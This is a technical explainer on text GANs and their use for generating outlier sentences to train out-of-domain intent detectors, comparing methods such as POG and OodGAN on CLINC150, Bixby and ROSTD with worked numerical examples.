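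The discriminator can produce a gradient that shows how to change each number in a word's embedding to make the sentence look more real. Changing a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 still gives an image, but changing a number in an embedding by 0.01 almost certainly gives a vector that is not the embedding of any word. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, an early GAN for text, pointed out that a "slight change" to a word makes little sense because the vocabulary probably has no word to match it.

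Suppose a generator for the phone assistant has written "turn on the" and has three candidates for the next word. The logits are 2.0 for "torch", 1.9 for "Wi-Fi" and 0 for "Bluetooth", so the probabilities are 49%, 44% and 7%. The phone has a torch and Wi-Fi but no Bluetooth, so only "Bluetooth" produces an outlier.

If the generator always picks the word with the highest logit, it writes "torch". Raising the Wi-Fi logit from 1.90 to 1.95 doesn't change this, but raising it to 2.01 switches the word to "Wi-Fi". Because the choice jumps from one word to the other, its derivative with respect to the logit is zero everywhere except at a tie, where it is undefined. Training multiplies the discriminator's gradient by this derivative, so the generator receives a gradient of zero whatever the discriminator's gradient is.

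Picking words at random doesn't let gradients through either. Drawing a word according to its probability is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the word with the largest total. If the noise is −0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, the totals are 1.8, 2.3 and 1.2, so the generator outputs "Wi-Fi". With the noise held fixed, a small change in a logit still almost always leaves the word unchanged. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, noted that the gradient through this choice is also zero.

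The probabilities, however, change smoothly. Raising the Wi-Fi logit by 0.05 raises the probability of "Wi-Fi" from 44.4% to 45.6%. *GAN Augmented Text Anomaly Detection with Sequences of Deep Statistics* (Ben Fadhel and Nyarko, 2019) sorted the early fixes for this problem into reinforcement learning and continuous approximation. Both use this smooth change.

### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning trains a generator with a reward for what it writes, and needs no derivative of the reward. The REINFORCE algorithm, the basic policy gradient method, draws a word, obtains a reward R, and changes the logits in proportion to:

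- R · (1 − p_k) for the word it drew
- −R · p_k for every other word

Here p_k is the probability of word k. The larger the reward, the more the update favours the word that earned it.

Suppose the reward is 1 for "Bluetooth", because it makes a natural-sounding sentence that the classifier is unsure about, and 0.2 for each of the other two words. The effect on the Bluetooth logit depends on which word the generator draws.

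| Word drawn | Probability | Change to the Bluetooth logit |
|---|---|---|
| torch | 49% | −0.013 |
| Wi-Fi | 44% | −0.013 |
| Bluetooth | 7% | +0.934 |

The average change, +0.050, equals the derivative of the expected reward, so the method is unbiased. But 93% of draws move the logit slightly in the wrong direction, and the standard deviation of the change is 0.24, nearly five times the average. Averaging about 23 draws reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and reducing it to a tenth of the signal takes about 2,300 draws.

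Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward of 0.25, from every reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. With this baseline, their standard deviation falls to 0.17, and drawing "torch" raises the Bluetooth logit very slightly instead of lowering it.

Zheng and colleagues' generator for CLINC150 had a vocabulary of about 5,800 words. An untrained generator that gave them equal probabilities would draw "Bluetooth" about once in 5,800 attempts, and it can't receive a reward for using the word until it does. Yu and colleagues therefore first trained their generator as an ordinary language model. But a model trained on supported requests probably gives low probability to the words that would make a request unsupported, which is a drawback for generating outliers.

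Long sentences create another difficulty, because the discriminator of Yu and colleagues scores only finished sentences. They estimated each word's reward with Monte Carlo rollouts: the generator randomly completes the sentence from that word several times, and the reward is the completions' average score. If three completions of "turn on the Bluetooth" score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, "Bluetooth" gets a reward of 0.6. With ten completions per word, a 20-word sentence needs 190 completions, since the last word needs none.

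### Soft tokens and temperature

The continuous approximation gives the discriminator and the classifier a mixture of words instead of a single word. This mixture, called a soft token, is the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by the words' probabilities. In the example, it is 0.49 times the embedding of "torch", plus 0.44 times that of "Wi-Fi", plus 0.07 times that of "Bluetooth". A small change in any logit changes the mixture slightly, so ordinary gradients can reach the generator.

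Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, added the randomness of sampling to this idea. Their weight for word k is a softmax of the noisy logits, divided by a temperature τ:

weight_k = exp((logit_k + noise_k) / τ) / Σ_j exp((logit_j + noise_j) / τ)

The table applies this formula to the example, with the same noise as before. The last column is the derivative of the weight of "Wi-Fi" with respect to its own logit.

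| Temperature | torch | Wi-Fi | Bluetooth | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 37% | 30% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 31% | 52% | 17% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.002% | 0.07 |

The result is close to an even mixture of all the words at a high temperature and close to a single word at a low one, but at a low temperature the gradient varies widely from draw to draw. At a temperature of 0.1, the derivative is 0.07 because "Wi-Fi" leads by 0.5. It would be 2.5 if two words were tied, and about 0.0005 if one led by 1. Most draws therefore provide almost no gradient, and a few provide a very large one.

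Jang and colleagues started training at a high temperature and lowered it gradually. Zheng and colleagues did the same with soft tokens without added noise, lowering the temperature from 1 towards 0. Without noise, words with similar logits stay mixed for longer, and at a temperature of 0.1 the example still gives 73% "torch" and 27% "Wi-Fi".

No real sentence contains a mixture of words, so a discriminator can recognise sentences generated as soft tokens by their mixtures alone, without learning anything about language. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato blurred their real data too, giving the correct character a probability of about 0.9 and dividing the rest among the others.

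Mixtures are also a problem when the goal is to generate outliers. A classifier is likely to have low confidence on a mixture of "torch" and "Wi-Fi" because the two words belong to different intents, so the generator can satisfy the entropy term with such a mixture. But when it has to output an actual word, it produces "turn on the torch" or "turn on the Wi-Fi", which are both supported requests. Lowering the temperature reduces this problem but makes the gradients noisier.

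A variant called the straight-through estimator passes an actual word to the discriminator and uses the mixture only to compute the gradient. The gradient is biased because it comes from a slightly different calculation than the one that produced the discriminator's score. Researchers are still working on such estimators, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which lower temperatures reduce bias but increase variance.

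The first experiments with these methods were small. Jang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, using a latent code of 20 variables with ten possible values each. Its loss was 101.5 with Gumbel-softmax, 107.8 with the straight-through variant and 110.6 with REINFORCE. Choosing among ten values is much easier than choosing among thousands of words. As a proof of concept, Kusner and Hernández-Lobato trained a GAN on 5,000 strings of up to 12 characters, such as "x+x-x/x". Some of its outputs were nearly correct, but many had operators in the wrong places.

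### A continuous latent space

A third approach is to train the GAN on latent codes instead of words. An autoencoder first learns codes for sentences, as Vernekar and colleagues' autoencoder did for images. The GAN's generator then produces codes, and the discriminator compares them with the codes of real sentences. The numbers in a code can change by any amount, so the discriminator's gradient reaches the generator just as it does with images. The decoder is used only when a generated code has to be turned into a sentence.

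This doesn't entirely avoid the problem. If a classifier that reads words also steers the generator, its gradient has to pass through the decoder's word choices. Zheng and colleagues used soft tokens here, after testing them against a policy gradient. The decoder also has to produce sensible sentences from codes that don't come from any real sentence. Nearby codes can produce sentences with different meanings, because a small step between them can change a crucial word.

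### Small edits and changes in meaning

Even with a perfect gradient, the meaning of sentences would pose a second difficulty. The table compares "turn on the torch please" with four other requests to the same assistant.

| Request | Words it shares with the original | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "turn on the flashlight please" | all but one | the same intent |
| "turn on the Wi-Fi please" | all but one | another supported intent |
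| "turn on the Bluetooth please" | all but one | an outlier |
| "I need some light" | none | the same intent |

Three of these requests differ from the original by one word, and they have three different outcomes. The request that shares no words with the original has the same intent. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to whether a sentence is an outlier. Distance between embeddings has a similar weakness, because words used in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. "Wi-Fi" and "Bluetooth" are probably close together, although one is supported and the other isn't.

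Distance is more useful for finding outliers in images than in text. A small change to a photograph of a truck usually leaves it recognisable as a truck, so it makes sense to look for outliers a short distance outside the data. The smallest possible change to a sentence may already make it an outlier, while a complete rewording may not. Whether a sentence is an outlier also depends on the product. "Turn on the Bluetooth" is an ordinary request on a phone that has Bluetooth, so nothing in the sentence itself makes it an outlier.

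Training usually rewards the generator for sentences on which an auxiliary classifier's predictions have high entropy. As with images, the generator then gets little reward for outliers on which the classifier is confidently wrong. In the earlier example with a Wi-Fi logit of 6, the entropy for the Bluetooth request is only 0.22 out of a possible 1.39. A jumble such as "alarm torch Wi-Fi music" might well earn a higher reward, because it contains a word from each of the four intents. The discriminator is supposed to reject such jumbles, but it cannot distinguish natural sentences that the phone supports from those it doesn't.

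Marek, Auvray and colleagues encountered this difficulty in *OodGAN* (2021) when they applied the SeqGAN approach directly to words, with an extra reward for sentences that the auxiliary classifier couldn't assign to an intent. Some of the generated sentences still meant much the same as training requests, and training on them would teach the detector to reject supported queries. They used an automatic filter to remove generated sentences that were too similar to real ones. Such a filter needs its own measure of similarity, and a strict filter could also remove the Bluetooth request.

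A gradient can help choose which word of a real sentence to swap, but whether the new sentence is an outlier depends on its meaning, so a better gradient estimator doesn't solve this problem.

### Text GANs compared with ordinary language models

An ordinary language model is trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters to give each actual next word in real text a higher probability. When generating, it has to continue its own text, which it never did in training, so its mistakes can accumulate. Researchers hoped that GANs would do better because a GAN is trained on its own output.

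The first results were encouraging. Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as a stand-in for a real language, trained generators on 10,000 of its sequences, and measured the probability the network assigned to each generator's output. SeqGAN had a negative log-likelihood of 8.74, against 9.04 for an ordinary language model, where lower is better. In another test, 70 experts judged whether Chinese poems were written by humans. They attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to humans, compared with 42% of the language model's and 60% of the real ones.

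The first test does not measure variety, so a generator that repeats one very probable sequence gets an excellent score. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Language GANs Falling Short* by lowering the sampling temperature of an ordinary language model. At a temperature of 0.4, its score improved to 5.50, better than SeqGAN's 8.74 and the 7.04 of a later system, LeakGAN. In the three-word example, the same temperature would reduce the probability of "Bluetooth" from 6.6% to 0.4%. Low temperatures make text more typical by removing unusual words, which outliers often need.

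Caccia and colleagues ran each model at many temperatures to compare the quality of its text at every level of diversity. They built their own GAN from the best features of earlier ones and tried 300 combinations of settings for it, against 50 for the language model. The language model beat every GAN trained by reinforcement learning across the whole range. The best GANs had long pretraining and very small learning rates, so they had hardly changed from the language models they started as. Output diversity also fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

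A GAN trained with a continuous approximation could also lose diversity. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a model's sentences share with one another. In a comparison that Caccia and colleagues compiled from earlier work, Self-BLEU for five-word sequences was 0.24 for real news sentences and 0.96 for TextGAN, which used soft tokens. TextGAN was writing almost the same sentence repeatedly. This repetition matters more than awkward grammar for training a detector, because a detector learns little more from a thousand near-copies of one outlier than from a single example.

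de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, found that the noise of policy gradients was manageable. Their ScratchGAN had no language-model pretraining. Its discriminator scored every partial sentence, so each word had its own reward without rollouts, and large batches averaged out much of the noise. Increasing the batch size improved the results more than any other change. None of 50 training runs with different random seeds collapsed. An attempt with a straight-through gradient failed.

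ScratchGAN roughly matched an ordinary language model. It did slightly better on a measure that compares the embeddings of real and generated sentences, but its output appeared less diverse on other measures. Its perplexity on news text was 154, against 42 for the language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the actual next word, so 154 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%. The language model has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained directly to lower perplexity, but the gap is still large.

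de Masson d'Autume and colleagues also demonstrated how little some standard measures reveal about meaning. BLEU, which counts word sequences that also occur in real text, gave real news sentences a score of 20.73. A simple model that looks only at the previous four words scored 20.67, although its sentences were very poor.

*InitialGAN* (2022) reported what it described as the first language GAN to outperform maximum likelihood without pretraining. It also acknowledged that language GANs train slowly, because they must generate each word before starting the next. This makes them difficult to train on large amounts of text. By contrast, a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can process all the words of a real training sentence at once.

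### What replaced text GANs

Large language models trained by maximum likelihood have replaced GANs for general text generation. Their main training avoids the gradient problem because it never has to pass a gradient through a word the model has chosen. The correct next word comes from real text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, which changes smoothly with the logits. If a training sentence continues with "Bluetooth" in the three-word example, training raises that word's logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.93, with no noise from sampling a word.

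Text diffusion models, which developers were scaling up in 2025 and 2026, avoid the problem in a similar way. A common kind hides some words of a real sentence and learns to restore them, again by raising the probability of known words. To generate text, it starts with every word hidden and fills them in over several steps. Other kinds add noise to embeddings and learn to remove it. A classifier's gradient can guide these embeddings directly, but the model eventually has to turn them into words. Neither approach solves the meaning problem by itself, because a model trained only on supported requests learns to write more supported requests.

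Many large language models also go through reinforcement learning after their initial training. The model writes complete answers, a learned scorer or an automatic check rates them, and a policy gradient makes high-scoring answers more likely. This gets around the gradient problem in the same basic way as SeqGAN, but it starts from a much better language model, and the reward need not come from a discriminator. It requires many samples, and it helps produce outliers with the right meaning only if the reward correctly identifies requests outside the known intents.

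Large language models' broad knowledge of language is more useful for the meaning problem. Someone can give a model the assistant's list of intents and ask for a natural request that fits none of them, without using a gradient from the classifier. The model may correctly treat "flashlight" as another word for "torch" and Bluetooth as a different feature from Wi-Fi. But it can still get the boundary of an intent wrong, especially when the list contains 150 intents described only by short names.

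## Generating outlier sentences through an autoencoder

Zheng and colleagues observed that most outliers a voice assistant receives share phrases or patterns with supported requests but match none of its intents. Their pseudo-OOD generation (POG) model is designed to produce such sentences after training only on supported requests.

POG has five networks. An encoder and a decoder learn codes for real requests, a generator and a discriminator form a GAN that produces new codes, and an auxiliary classifier steers the generator away from the known intents.

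### Encoding and decoding a request

Suppose the encoder reads the training request "turn on the torch please". It is an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time, and it compresses the request into a latent code z. Training then adds random noise ε to the code, drawn for each number from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The decoder, another LSTM, has to recover the request from the noisy code:

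reconstruction loss = average of −log P(request | z + ε)

If the decoder gives the five correct words probabilities of 90%, 95%, 95%, 60% and 90%, the whole request has a probability of 43.9% and the loss is 0.82. The 60% for "torch" contributes 0.51 of that loss.

The noise is there because the generator will later produce codes that belong to no real sentence, and an ordinary autoencoder decodes such codes badly. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) decoded points on the line between the codes of a sentence about buying groceries and one about horses. One result was "horses are to buy any groceries". In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) explained that a powerful enough autoencoder can assign codes to sentences arbitrarily, so similar sentences need not have similar codes.

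With noise, the decoder has to produce the same request from many different codes around z. Where the codes for two requests overlap, the decoder may produce the wrong request, which increases the loss less if the two share most of their words. Training therefore pushes the encoder to put similar requests close together.

The noise also makes reconstruction less accurate. Zheng and colleagues took the technique from *Towards Text Generation with Adversarially Learned Neural Outlines* (Subramanian, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018), which measured its effect on image captions. Without noise, reconstructions had a BLEU score of 64.5. With a noise level of 0.20, the score fell to 37.5, but a GAN-generated code that had decoded to "the young men are playing volleyball in the ball" now decoded to "a young child is playing with a ball". POG's noise level of 1 is five times as high. An encoder can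 partly cancel noise by producing larger codes, but an LSTM's outputs can't exceed 1. If POG uses those outputs directly as the code, the noise is about as large as the code.

There are other ways to smooth the codes. The variational autoencoder of Bowman and colleagues encodes each sentence as a region instead of a point, but its decoder tends to ignore the code and act as an ordinary language model. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, trained the encoder against the discriminator so that real codes also move towards generated ones, whereas in POG the discriminator does not affect the encoder. When they swapped four pairs of words in a sentence before encoding it, the error in recovering the original was 7.5 with their method and 10.0 with a plain autoencoder. With no swaps, the plain autoencoder did better, at 1.1 against 2.2.

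### Generating new codes

To write a new sentence, the generator takes a vector of random numbers and turns it into a fake code. The discriminator compares fake codes with the encoder's codes for real requests. Unlike the discriminators described so far, it outputs a score with no upper or lower limit, not a probability:

- discriminator loss = average score of fake codes − average score of real codes
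- generator loss = −(average score of fake codes)

These are the losses of a Wasserstein GAN, which measures how far the fake codes would have to move to match the real ones. Suppose a code is a single number, all real codes are at 0 and all fake ones are at 3. If the discriminator's score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it separates the two groups most by scoring the real codes 0 and the fake ones −3. The gap between the scores then equals the distance between the codes, and the generator's gradient has a size of 1 at any distance. In an ordinary GAN, if the discriminator gives a fake code a 0.01% chance of being real, the gradient passed back through its logit is only 0.0001.

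This depends on limiting the slope of the score, because otherwise the discriminator could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a gradient penalty, the average of (slope − 1)², measured at random points between real and fake codes. A slope of 1.5 gives a penalty of 0.25. The penalty makes training more stable but doesn't guarantee that it converges. In the one-parameter GAN described earlier, the solution requires a slope of zero, but this penalty pulls the slope towards 1.

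On their own, these losses would only teach the generator to produce more supported requests.

### Steering sentences away from the intents

The auxiliary classifier has to push the generated sentences away from all the known intents. It learns to recognise intents from the decoder's reconstructions of real requests, using ordinary cross-entropy. The generator then has a second loss:

entropy loss = −(average entropy of the auxiliary classifier's predictions on generated sentences)

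CLINC150 has 150 intents, so this loss ranges from 0, when the classifier gives one intent all the probability, to −log 150 ≈ −5.01, when it gives every intent the same probability.

The word-choice problem returns here because the auxiliary classifier takes sentences as input, not codes. Zheng and colleagues avoid it by using soft tokens and lowering the temperature during training. Early on, the classifier might receive a blend of "torch" and "Wi-Fi", which lets gradients through, and later something close to one word. The classifier is also given soft tokens when it learns the intents of real requests, so the generator can't confuse it merely by producing blends.

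Each round of training first updates the autoencoder and the auxiliary classifier, then the discriminator, and finally the generator. The generator gets two updates, one to lower its Wasserstein loss, which keeps its codes close to those of real requests, and one to lower the entropy loss.

The auxiliary classifier starts untrained and learns alongside the other networks. *Accuracy on In-Domain Samples Matters When Building Out-of-Domain detectors* (Zheng and Chen, 2022) explained that the generator may learn to ignore a classifier trained in advance and produce too many sentences with known intents. Filtering also helped to remove such sentences.

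Zheng and colleagues trained a separate classifier as the detector, using the 15,000 real requests and an equal number of generated sentences, and applied the entropy penalty to the generated ones. POG thus avoids one problem of Lee and colleagues' GAN, in which the generator and the final classifier optimise the same term. But it still favours sentences for which an ordinary classifier already gives uncertain predictions.

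Vocabulary is another limit. The decoder could write only the roughly 5,800 words in the training requests, while the final classifier's vocabulary had 8,300. If no supported request mentions Bluetooth, POG can't generate a request about Bluetooth.

### Results on three test sets

Zheng and colleagues tested POG on CLINC150 and on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. They also tested the Bixby classifiers on chat messages. The table gives FPR95 (here, the percentage of outliers accepted), averaged over ten runs. All the detectors use the same classifier architecture.

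| Detector | CLINC150 | Bixby | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, highest probability | 39.7 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| ODIN | 26.0 | 77.6 | 37.9 |
| Random word replacement | 34.0 | 77.9 | 19.2 |
| POG | 25.0 | 76.2 | 7.7 |
| POG with policy gradients | 39.2 | 80.2 | 40.1 |
| POG without latent noise | 35.2 | 79.2 | 33.1 |
| Unlabelled queries as outliers | 33.2 | 96.4 | 38.4 |
| POG with unlabelled queries | 23.7 | 71.7 | 7.6 |

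On CLINC150, POG lowered FPR95 from 39.7% to 25.0%, so the classifier accepted about 250 of the 1,000 test outliers instead of 397. Accuracy on the supported intents rose slightly, from 92.6% to 93.3%. (An earlier GAN that generated feature vectors instead of sentences accepted 94.4% of the outliers.)

ODIN, the best of the other detectors, came within about ten test outliers of POG without using any outliers. It takes an ordinary trained classifier, divides its logits by a temperature and slightly perturbs its last layer of features before taking the highest probability. Zheng and colleagues report significance tests only for the version of POG with unlabelled queries, so it isn't clear that POG itself is better than ODIN on this dataset. They also didn't apply ODIN to the classifier trained with POG's sentences, which would have shown whether the two improvements add up. Marek and colleagues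 later reimplemented POG and couldn't reproduce its CLINC150 result.

The random-replacement detector also trains on artificial outliers, but these are real requests with about half their words replaced at random. This crude method achieved about 39% of POG's improvement over the plain classifier on CLINC150 and 74% on the chat messages.

### Soft tokens, policy gradients and latent noise

POG lost nearly all of its benefit on CLINC150 when it used a policy gradient instead of soft tokens. Its FPR95 was 39.2%, almost the same as the plain classifier's, and its AUROC was only slightly better, at 93.9% against 92.9%. On Bixby, this version did worse than the plain classifier.

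Soft tokens clearly worked better than policy gradients here, but the comparison used only one implementation of policy gradients. Zheng and colleagues don't describe a baseline or any other way of reducing the noise in the rewards. The later success of ScratchGAN depended heavily on large batches, so a better-tuned policy gradient might have narrowed the gap.

The policy gradient also replaced only the route from the auxiliary classifier to the generator, and left the GAN on latent codes unchanged. The result suggests that imitating real codes isn't enough, and that the generated sentences become useful when the entropy loss can steer them. A version of POG without an auxiliary classifier would have tested this directly, but Zheng and colleagues didn't include one.

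Removing the latent noise raised FPR95 on CLINC150 from 25.0% to 35.2%. With either of these two parts removed, POG did worse than random word replacement on all three test sets, so the GAN was worth its complexity only when both worked.

### Near outliers from Bixby and far outliers from chat

The Bixby requests cover 1,310 intents in 67 domains. Zheng and colleagues withheld 310 intents at random and used the requests for those intents as outliers, so these are near outliers. POG reduced FPR95 on them only from 77.8% to 76.2%, which means the classifier accepted about 19 fewer of the 1,200 test outliers. The chat messages, which are chitchat or nonsense from user logs, are mostly far outliers. On those, POG reduced FPR95 from 52.3% to 7.7%, so the classifier accepted about 92 of 1,200 messages instead of 628.

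Zheng and colleagues took this as confirmation that outliers resembling supported requests are harder to detect. The result also fits poorly with the idea behind POG, because they designed it to produce near outliers, but training on its outliers helped most with detecting far ones.

The labelling of the Bixby data may explain part of this. The classifier learned to predict the 67 domains, not the individual intents. Suppose an alarm domain has intents for setting, listing and deleting alarms, and deleting is withheld. "Delete my alarm" is then an outlier, but "alarm" is still the correct domain, so the classifier is right to predict it confidently. Domains have about 20 intents on average, so most withheld intents probably share a domain with supported ones.

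The auxiliary classifier would make this worse if it used the same labels, because its entropy loss rewards sentences that belong to no clear domain. The generator would then be less likely to produce sentences like "Delete my alarm", which has a very clear domain, than nonsensical chat messages, which fit none. As a result, POG would have trained the detector on outliers like those in the chat set rather than those in the Bixby set.

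CLINC150 lies in between. Its classes are individual intents, so a sentence from a supported domain can still be an outlier if it fits none of them. The gain on CLINC150 suggests that POG can help with some well-written near outliers, but the Bixby result shows that it may help little when an outlier differs from a known class only in the exact action requested.

### Adding unlabelled user queries

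Zheng and colleagues also built a version of POG, called AEPOG, that uses unlabelled queries, such as those in an assistant's user logs. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these queries too, and the discriminator treats their codes as real. The generator can then imitate codes from real outliers, and the auxiliary classifier steers it towards the queries that fit no intent.

For CLINC150, they mixed 10,000 supported queries with 250 outliers, so only 2.4% of the unlabelled data were outliers. FPR95 fell from 25.0% to 23.7%. For Bixby, they took 20,000 queries from user logs, and FPR95 fell from 76.2% to 71.7%, a much larger improvement than POG had achieved without unlabelled queries. They attributed the difference partly to a higher share of outliers in the Bixby data. The chat result hardly changed.

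The simpler option is to apply the entropy penalty directly to every unlabelled query, as if they were all outliers. On Bixby, this raised FPR95 to 96.4% and lowered AUROC to 33.7%, so the classifier usually scored an outlier as more familiar than a supported request.

Most of the unlabelled queries may well be supported. On CLINC150, 97.6% of them were, so the classifier was trained to be certain about labelled requests and unsure about unlabelled requests of the same kind. For a supported request, minimising the sum of the two losses gives the correct intent a probability of only about 26%. An ideal classifier would still score real outliers lower, at under 1%, so it could still detect them. On CLINC150, detection was better than the plain classifier's, with an FPR95 of 33.2% compared with 39.7%, but accuracy on the supported intents fell from 92.6% to 89.8%.

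An AUROC below 50% means that supported requests lost more confidence than the outliers. This could happen if the Bixby logs consisted mostly of common supported requests and rarely contained the withheld intents. AEPOG reduces this risk because it only learns to imitate the unlabelled queries and never labels them as outliers. The auxiliary classifier, trained on labelled examples of every intent, influences which queries it imitates.

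### Broken grammar as a cue

Zheng and colleagues published five randomly chosen POG sentences for CLINC150. Two are "Please obtain French" and "How can make my phone get". A third is a question about which meetings the user can schedule "there". A plea for help with a setting contains the error "an setting", and a request to include an email contains "my my dinner".

They say that POG combines words and phrases from supported requests "in a grammatical way", but at least three of the five samples are ungrammatical. The one about meetings reads most naturally, but it may be too close to a supported request, because CLINC150 has an intent for scheduling meetings. The samples from AEPOG are no better. For example, "How do you divided for pork" resembles real outliers such as "How do you fix a leaking sink" in form but makes no sense.

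Other GANs trained on sentence codes had similar trouble, even with far more data. Donahue and Rumshisky (2018), in *Adversarial Text Generation Without Reinforcement Learning*, trained one using two million sentences from books. One of its outputs was "The clock pulled his head away". Human raters compared its sentences with real ones and judged 55.6% of them less realistic, compared with 46.6% for an ordinary language model.

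A classifier could therefore reduce its loss on the generated sentences by lowering its confidence whenever the grammar is broken. This would help it reject nonsense in the chat set, but not a fluent request for a missing feature. The difference between the chat and Bixby results fits this explanation.

Grammar can't explain all of POG's improvement, though. Most of CLINC150's outliers are ordinary questions that people wrote, and POG improved detection of those too. Random word replacement breaks grammar more severely than POG does, but helped less. Grammar is also an unreliable cue in this dataset, where one human-written outlier is "How long do wire transfer take".

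A direct test would be to garble supported requests without changing their meaning, for example "torch on turn please", and check whether the classifier trained on POG's sentences rejects them more often than the plain classifier does. Zheng and colleagues report no such test. Accuracy on the supported intents doesn't measure these rejections, because a classifier can rank the right intent first while giving it a probability below the threshold. Such rejections matter in practice because users often speak in fragments and speech recognition adds mistakes.

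More fluent generators would weaken the grammatical cue. Zheng and Chen suggested using a pretrained GPT model as the generator, and *PLANNER* (2023) generates codes for whole paragraphs with a diffusion model instead of a GAN. But greater fluency makes it more important to control the meaning. "Please obtain French" is clumsy but probably harmless as an outlier. If a better decoder produced "please translate this into French" instead, the outlier would be a supported request, and training on it would teach the classifier to reject that request.

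## Generating outlier sentences word by word, and a disputed comparison

Marek and colleagues argued that the autoencoder makes a text GAN more complex and harder to train, so their OodGAN omits it. Its generator produces a sentence one word at a time, as SeqGAN does, and learns by policy gradient. OodGAN has three networks (a generator, a discriminator and an auxiliary classifier), while POG has five.

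The discriminator and the auxiliary classifier receive actual words, so the generator can't raise the classifier's uncertainty by blending "torch" with "Wi-Fi". But this means training the generator with policy gradients, which are noisy, and POG had done worse with them than with soft tokens.

### Two rewards and four stages of training

Each generated sentence receives two rewards. The discriminator's reward is for realism and is high when the sentence resembles a real request. The auxiliary classifier's reward is the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the sentence fits no single intent. Together, the rewards serve the same purpose as POG's two generator losses.

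The first three of the four training stages train the networks separately. The generator learns to imitate supported requests through ordinary language modeling, the discriminator learns to tell real requests from generated ones, and the auxiliary classifier learns the known intents. In the fourth stage, the generator and the discriminator train against each other while the auxiliary classifier stays fixed.

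Marek and colleagues then trained the detector much as Zheng and colleagues had, applying the entropy penalty to the generated sentences.

### Why the generator repeated itself

When Marek and colleagues added the two rewards, the generator collapsed and repeatedly produced one sentence with a high total reward.

A policy gradient raises the average reward, which does not by itself encourage variety. Suppose a generator can write only three sentences, with total rewards of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3. Its average reward is 1.4 if it writes all three equally often, but 1.5 if it writes only the first.

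The discriminator can fail to prevent this. It can learn that the repeated sentence is fake and lower the realism reward, but the auxiliary classifier is fixed, so the sentence's entropy reward never falls. In an invented example with both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the repeated sentence starts with 0.8 for realism and 0.9 for entropy. Once the discriminator learns to detect it, the realism reward drops to 0.1, for a total of 1.0. A new sentence with 0.6 for realism and 0.2 for entropy totals only 0.8, so the generator still gets a higher reward by repeating itself.

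The remedy was to alternate the rewards, training the generator on one at a time. In a realism round, the repeated sentence gets a reward of 0.1 and the fresh one gets 0.6, so the generator becomes less likely to produce the repeated sentence.

It isn't obvious why alternating between the two rewards should be enough to prevent the collapse. The policy gradient is proportional to the reward, so for a given generator, the expected update for the sum of two rewards equals the sum of the expected updates for each. If the steps are small, alternating should behave much like adding the rewards. It probably helped because the steps were not small, and each round changed the generator and the discriminator before the next one began. Alternating is a practical fix, and the collapse could still return on other data.

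Marek and colleagues' filter removed duplicates as well as near-copies of real requests. Removing duplicates stops one sentence from dominating the detector's training, but it doesn't make the generator's output more varied. If nine in ten generated sentences are the same, collecting 1,000 different ones takes roughly 10,000 attempts, and more if the rest also repeat.

### Results on ROSTD

One of the two test sets, ROSTD, comes from *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019). It adds about 4,600 outliers to an existing collection of requests about subjects such as alarms and the weather, which has 12 intents and about 30,500 training requests. Gangal and colleagues showed annotators examples of every intent and asked them to write grammatical, sensible sentences that fitted none of the intents. Other annotators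 then checked each sentence. The outliers include "fix a pot of coffee" and "What color goes well with navy blue?", and many have little to do with alarms or the weather.

Marek and colleagues reported an FPR95 67% lower than the previous best. Gangal and colleagues' best detector had an FPR95 of 7.41%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 7.41% of supported requests. A 67% reduction from that would leave about 2.4%.

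The generated outliers don't account for all of that. Marek and colleagues' classifier, trained without outliers, already had an AUROC of 97.64% on ROSTD. Gangal and colleagues' best detector had 98.22%, but their plain classifier had only 70.75%. Most of the gap between a poor detector and a very good one on this dataset therefore doesn't come from training on outliers.

Part of it comes from the detection score. ROSTD's classes are very uneven in size, and a classifier that can't tell which class an input belongs to may give more probability to the most common classes instead of treating all 12 equally. When Gangal and colleagues scored inputs by how far the prediction was from uniform, AUROC was 76.9%. When they measured the distance from the class frequencies instead, AUROC rose to 95.8% with no change to the training.

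The choice of network matters as much. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) compared several classifiers on ROSTD, all trained without outliers and using their highest class probability as the detection score. An LSTM had an AUROC of 73.7%, a classifier that only counts words had 94.2%, and a convolutional network had 95.2%.

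### Results on CLINC150 and the failed reimplementation

On CLINC150, Marek and colleagues claimed that OodGAN achieved a 28% relative reduction in FPR95 over the previous best method, POG. But they compared it with their own version of POG, which did much worse than the original, with an AUROC of 88.79% against the 95.41% that Zheng and colleagues had published.

The table puts each method beside a plain classifier from the same paper. All figures are AUROC on CLINC150, in per cent.

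| Experimenters | Generated outliers | Plain classifier | With generated outliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | POG | 92.86 | 95.41 | +2.55 |
| Marek and colleagues | OodGAN | 90.89 | 91.24 | +0.35 |
| Marek and colleagues | Their version of POG | 90.89 | 88.79 | −2.10 |

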